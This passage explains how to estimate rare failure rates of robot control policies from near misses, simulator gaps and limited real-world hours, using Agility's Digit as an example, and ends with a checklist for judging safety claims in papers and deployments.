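Suppose a robot tilts more than 20 degrees in 100 out of 2,000 episodes, exceeds that threshold by 3 degrees on average, and falls if it reaches 50 degrees. The estimated fall rate is 0.05 × P(excess > 30):

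| Shape ξ | Estimated fall rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 440,000 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 500 billion |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can't tell these three cases apart.

More data would narrow the range, but the estimate can still be badly wrong if falls don't develop like near misses. Suppose ξ is 0 but the robot can't recover once it tilts past 35 degrees. The true fall rate is then 0.05 × e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. There is roughly a 50% chance that none of the 2,000 test episodes passes 35 degrees. In that case, the engineers would have data only from smaller tilts and would estimate a fall rate of 1 in 440,000.

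Some failures have no near misses from which to extrapolate. Policy A's ordinary returns, for example, are all the same, so they give no information about its crash. Extrapolation works best when it goes only a little beyond the observed data and uses a measurement that changes steadily as the robot approaches failure. Engineers can also check the extrapolated results against failures they find by searching.

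### Hazards missing from the simulator

CVaR and the other risk measures can't prepare a policy for an event that has zero probability in the simulator. The entropic measure multiplies each outcome's probability by a finite exponential weight, so a probability of zero stays zero, and the Wang distortion also leaves it unchanged. Searches for rare failures are likewise limited to events the simulator can produce. Uesato and colleagues tested only starting conditions that could also occur in training, and an adversary in a stress test can only use the disturbances that someone programmed.

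A few hazards missing from the simulator can cause most of the real failures. Suppose a robot fails on one in a million simulated trips, but one real trip in 1,000 involves something the simulator lacks, and the robot fails on a tenth of those. Its real failure rate is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the simulated rate. Making the policy ten times safer in simulation would lower the real rate by less than 1%.

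Varying the simulator's physics (domain randomisation) can add some of the missing hazards, such as wet metal stairs. But designers have to think of each quantity to vary, and training on a range of friction levels won't prepare a robot for a stair that gives way or a child who grabs its leg.

Randomisation also makes the measured failure rate depend on the ranges the designers choose. If they draw the friction coefficient evenly between 0.2 and 1.2, and the robot falls only when friction is below 0.25, the robot will fall in 5% of episodes. The same robot might never fall on dry carpet but fall every time on an icy loading dock. A separate failure rate for each condition is therefore more useful than one average.

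Staged deployment lets engineers discover hazards they had missed while the real robot can still do little harm. Earlier models of Agility's Digit robot had to work behind physical barriers, where a fall could damage equipment but was unlikely to hurt anyone. Agility has designed the new Digit 5 to work near people without barriers, and to stop or sit down if it might collide with someone.

The earlier hours are only partial evidence about the new robot, because Digit 5 has redesigned legs, lifts up to 50 pounds instead of about 35, and will come close to people. Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger safety risk near people.

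A company also cannot quickly establish a very low failure rate this way. After 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the rule of three still allows a rate as high as about three dangerous failures per 65,000 hours. An Agility executive talks of putting 150 robots in a warehouse. If each worked 20 hours a day, they would need 2.7 years to log 3 million hours, and a major software update during that time would weaken the evidence gathered before it.

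### A checklist for papers and deployments

1. **Is the failure defined?** Look for a physical event, such as a fall, a collision or a broken part, and for how the researchers detected it. A low return or time spent in a noisy region doesn't count.
2. **Does the risk level match the failure rate?** For a crash that happens once in 10,000 episodes, check whether the penalty is large enough to affect CVaR at the chosen α.
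3. **Did anyone count the failures?** The report should give the numbers of failures and trials for each policy, with separate counts for training and for the finished policy. To credit the risk measure, it also needs a risk-neutral version of the same algorithm.
4. **Did the robot do its job?** Check how often it finished the task, ran out of time or refused to start.
5. **Were there enough trials?** If there were no failures, divide three by the number of trials or hours. If the result is above the tolerable rate, the test was too small. If the researchers used a search to find failures, check that they corrected for it before giving a rate.
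6. **Did the tests go beyond the training conditions?** Look for hazards that were absent from training, separate results for each, and trials on the real robot. For a deployment, also ask who can stop the robot when it meets something new, and whether it will stay upright when they do.
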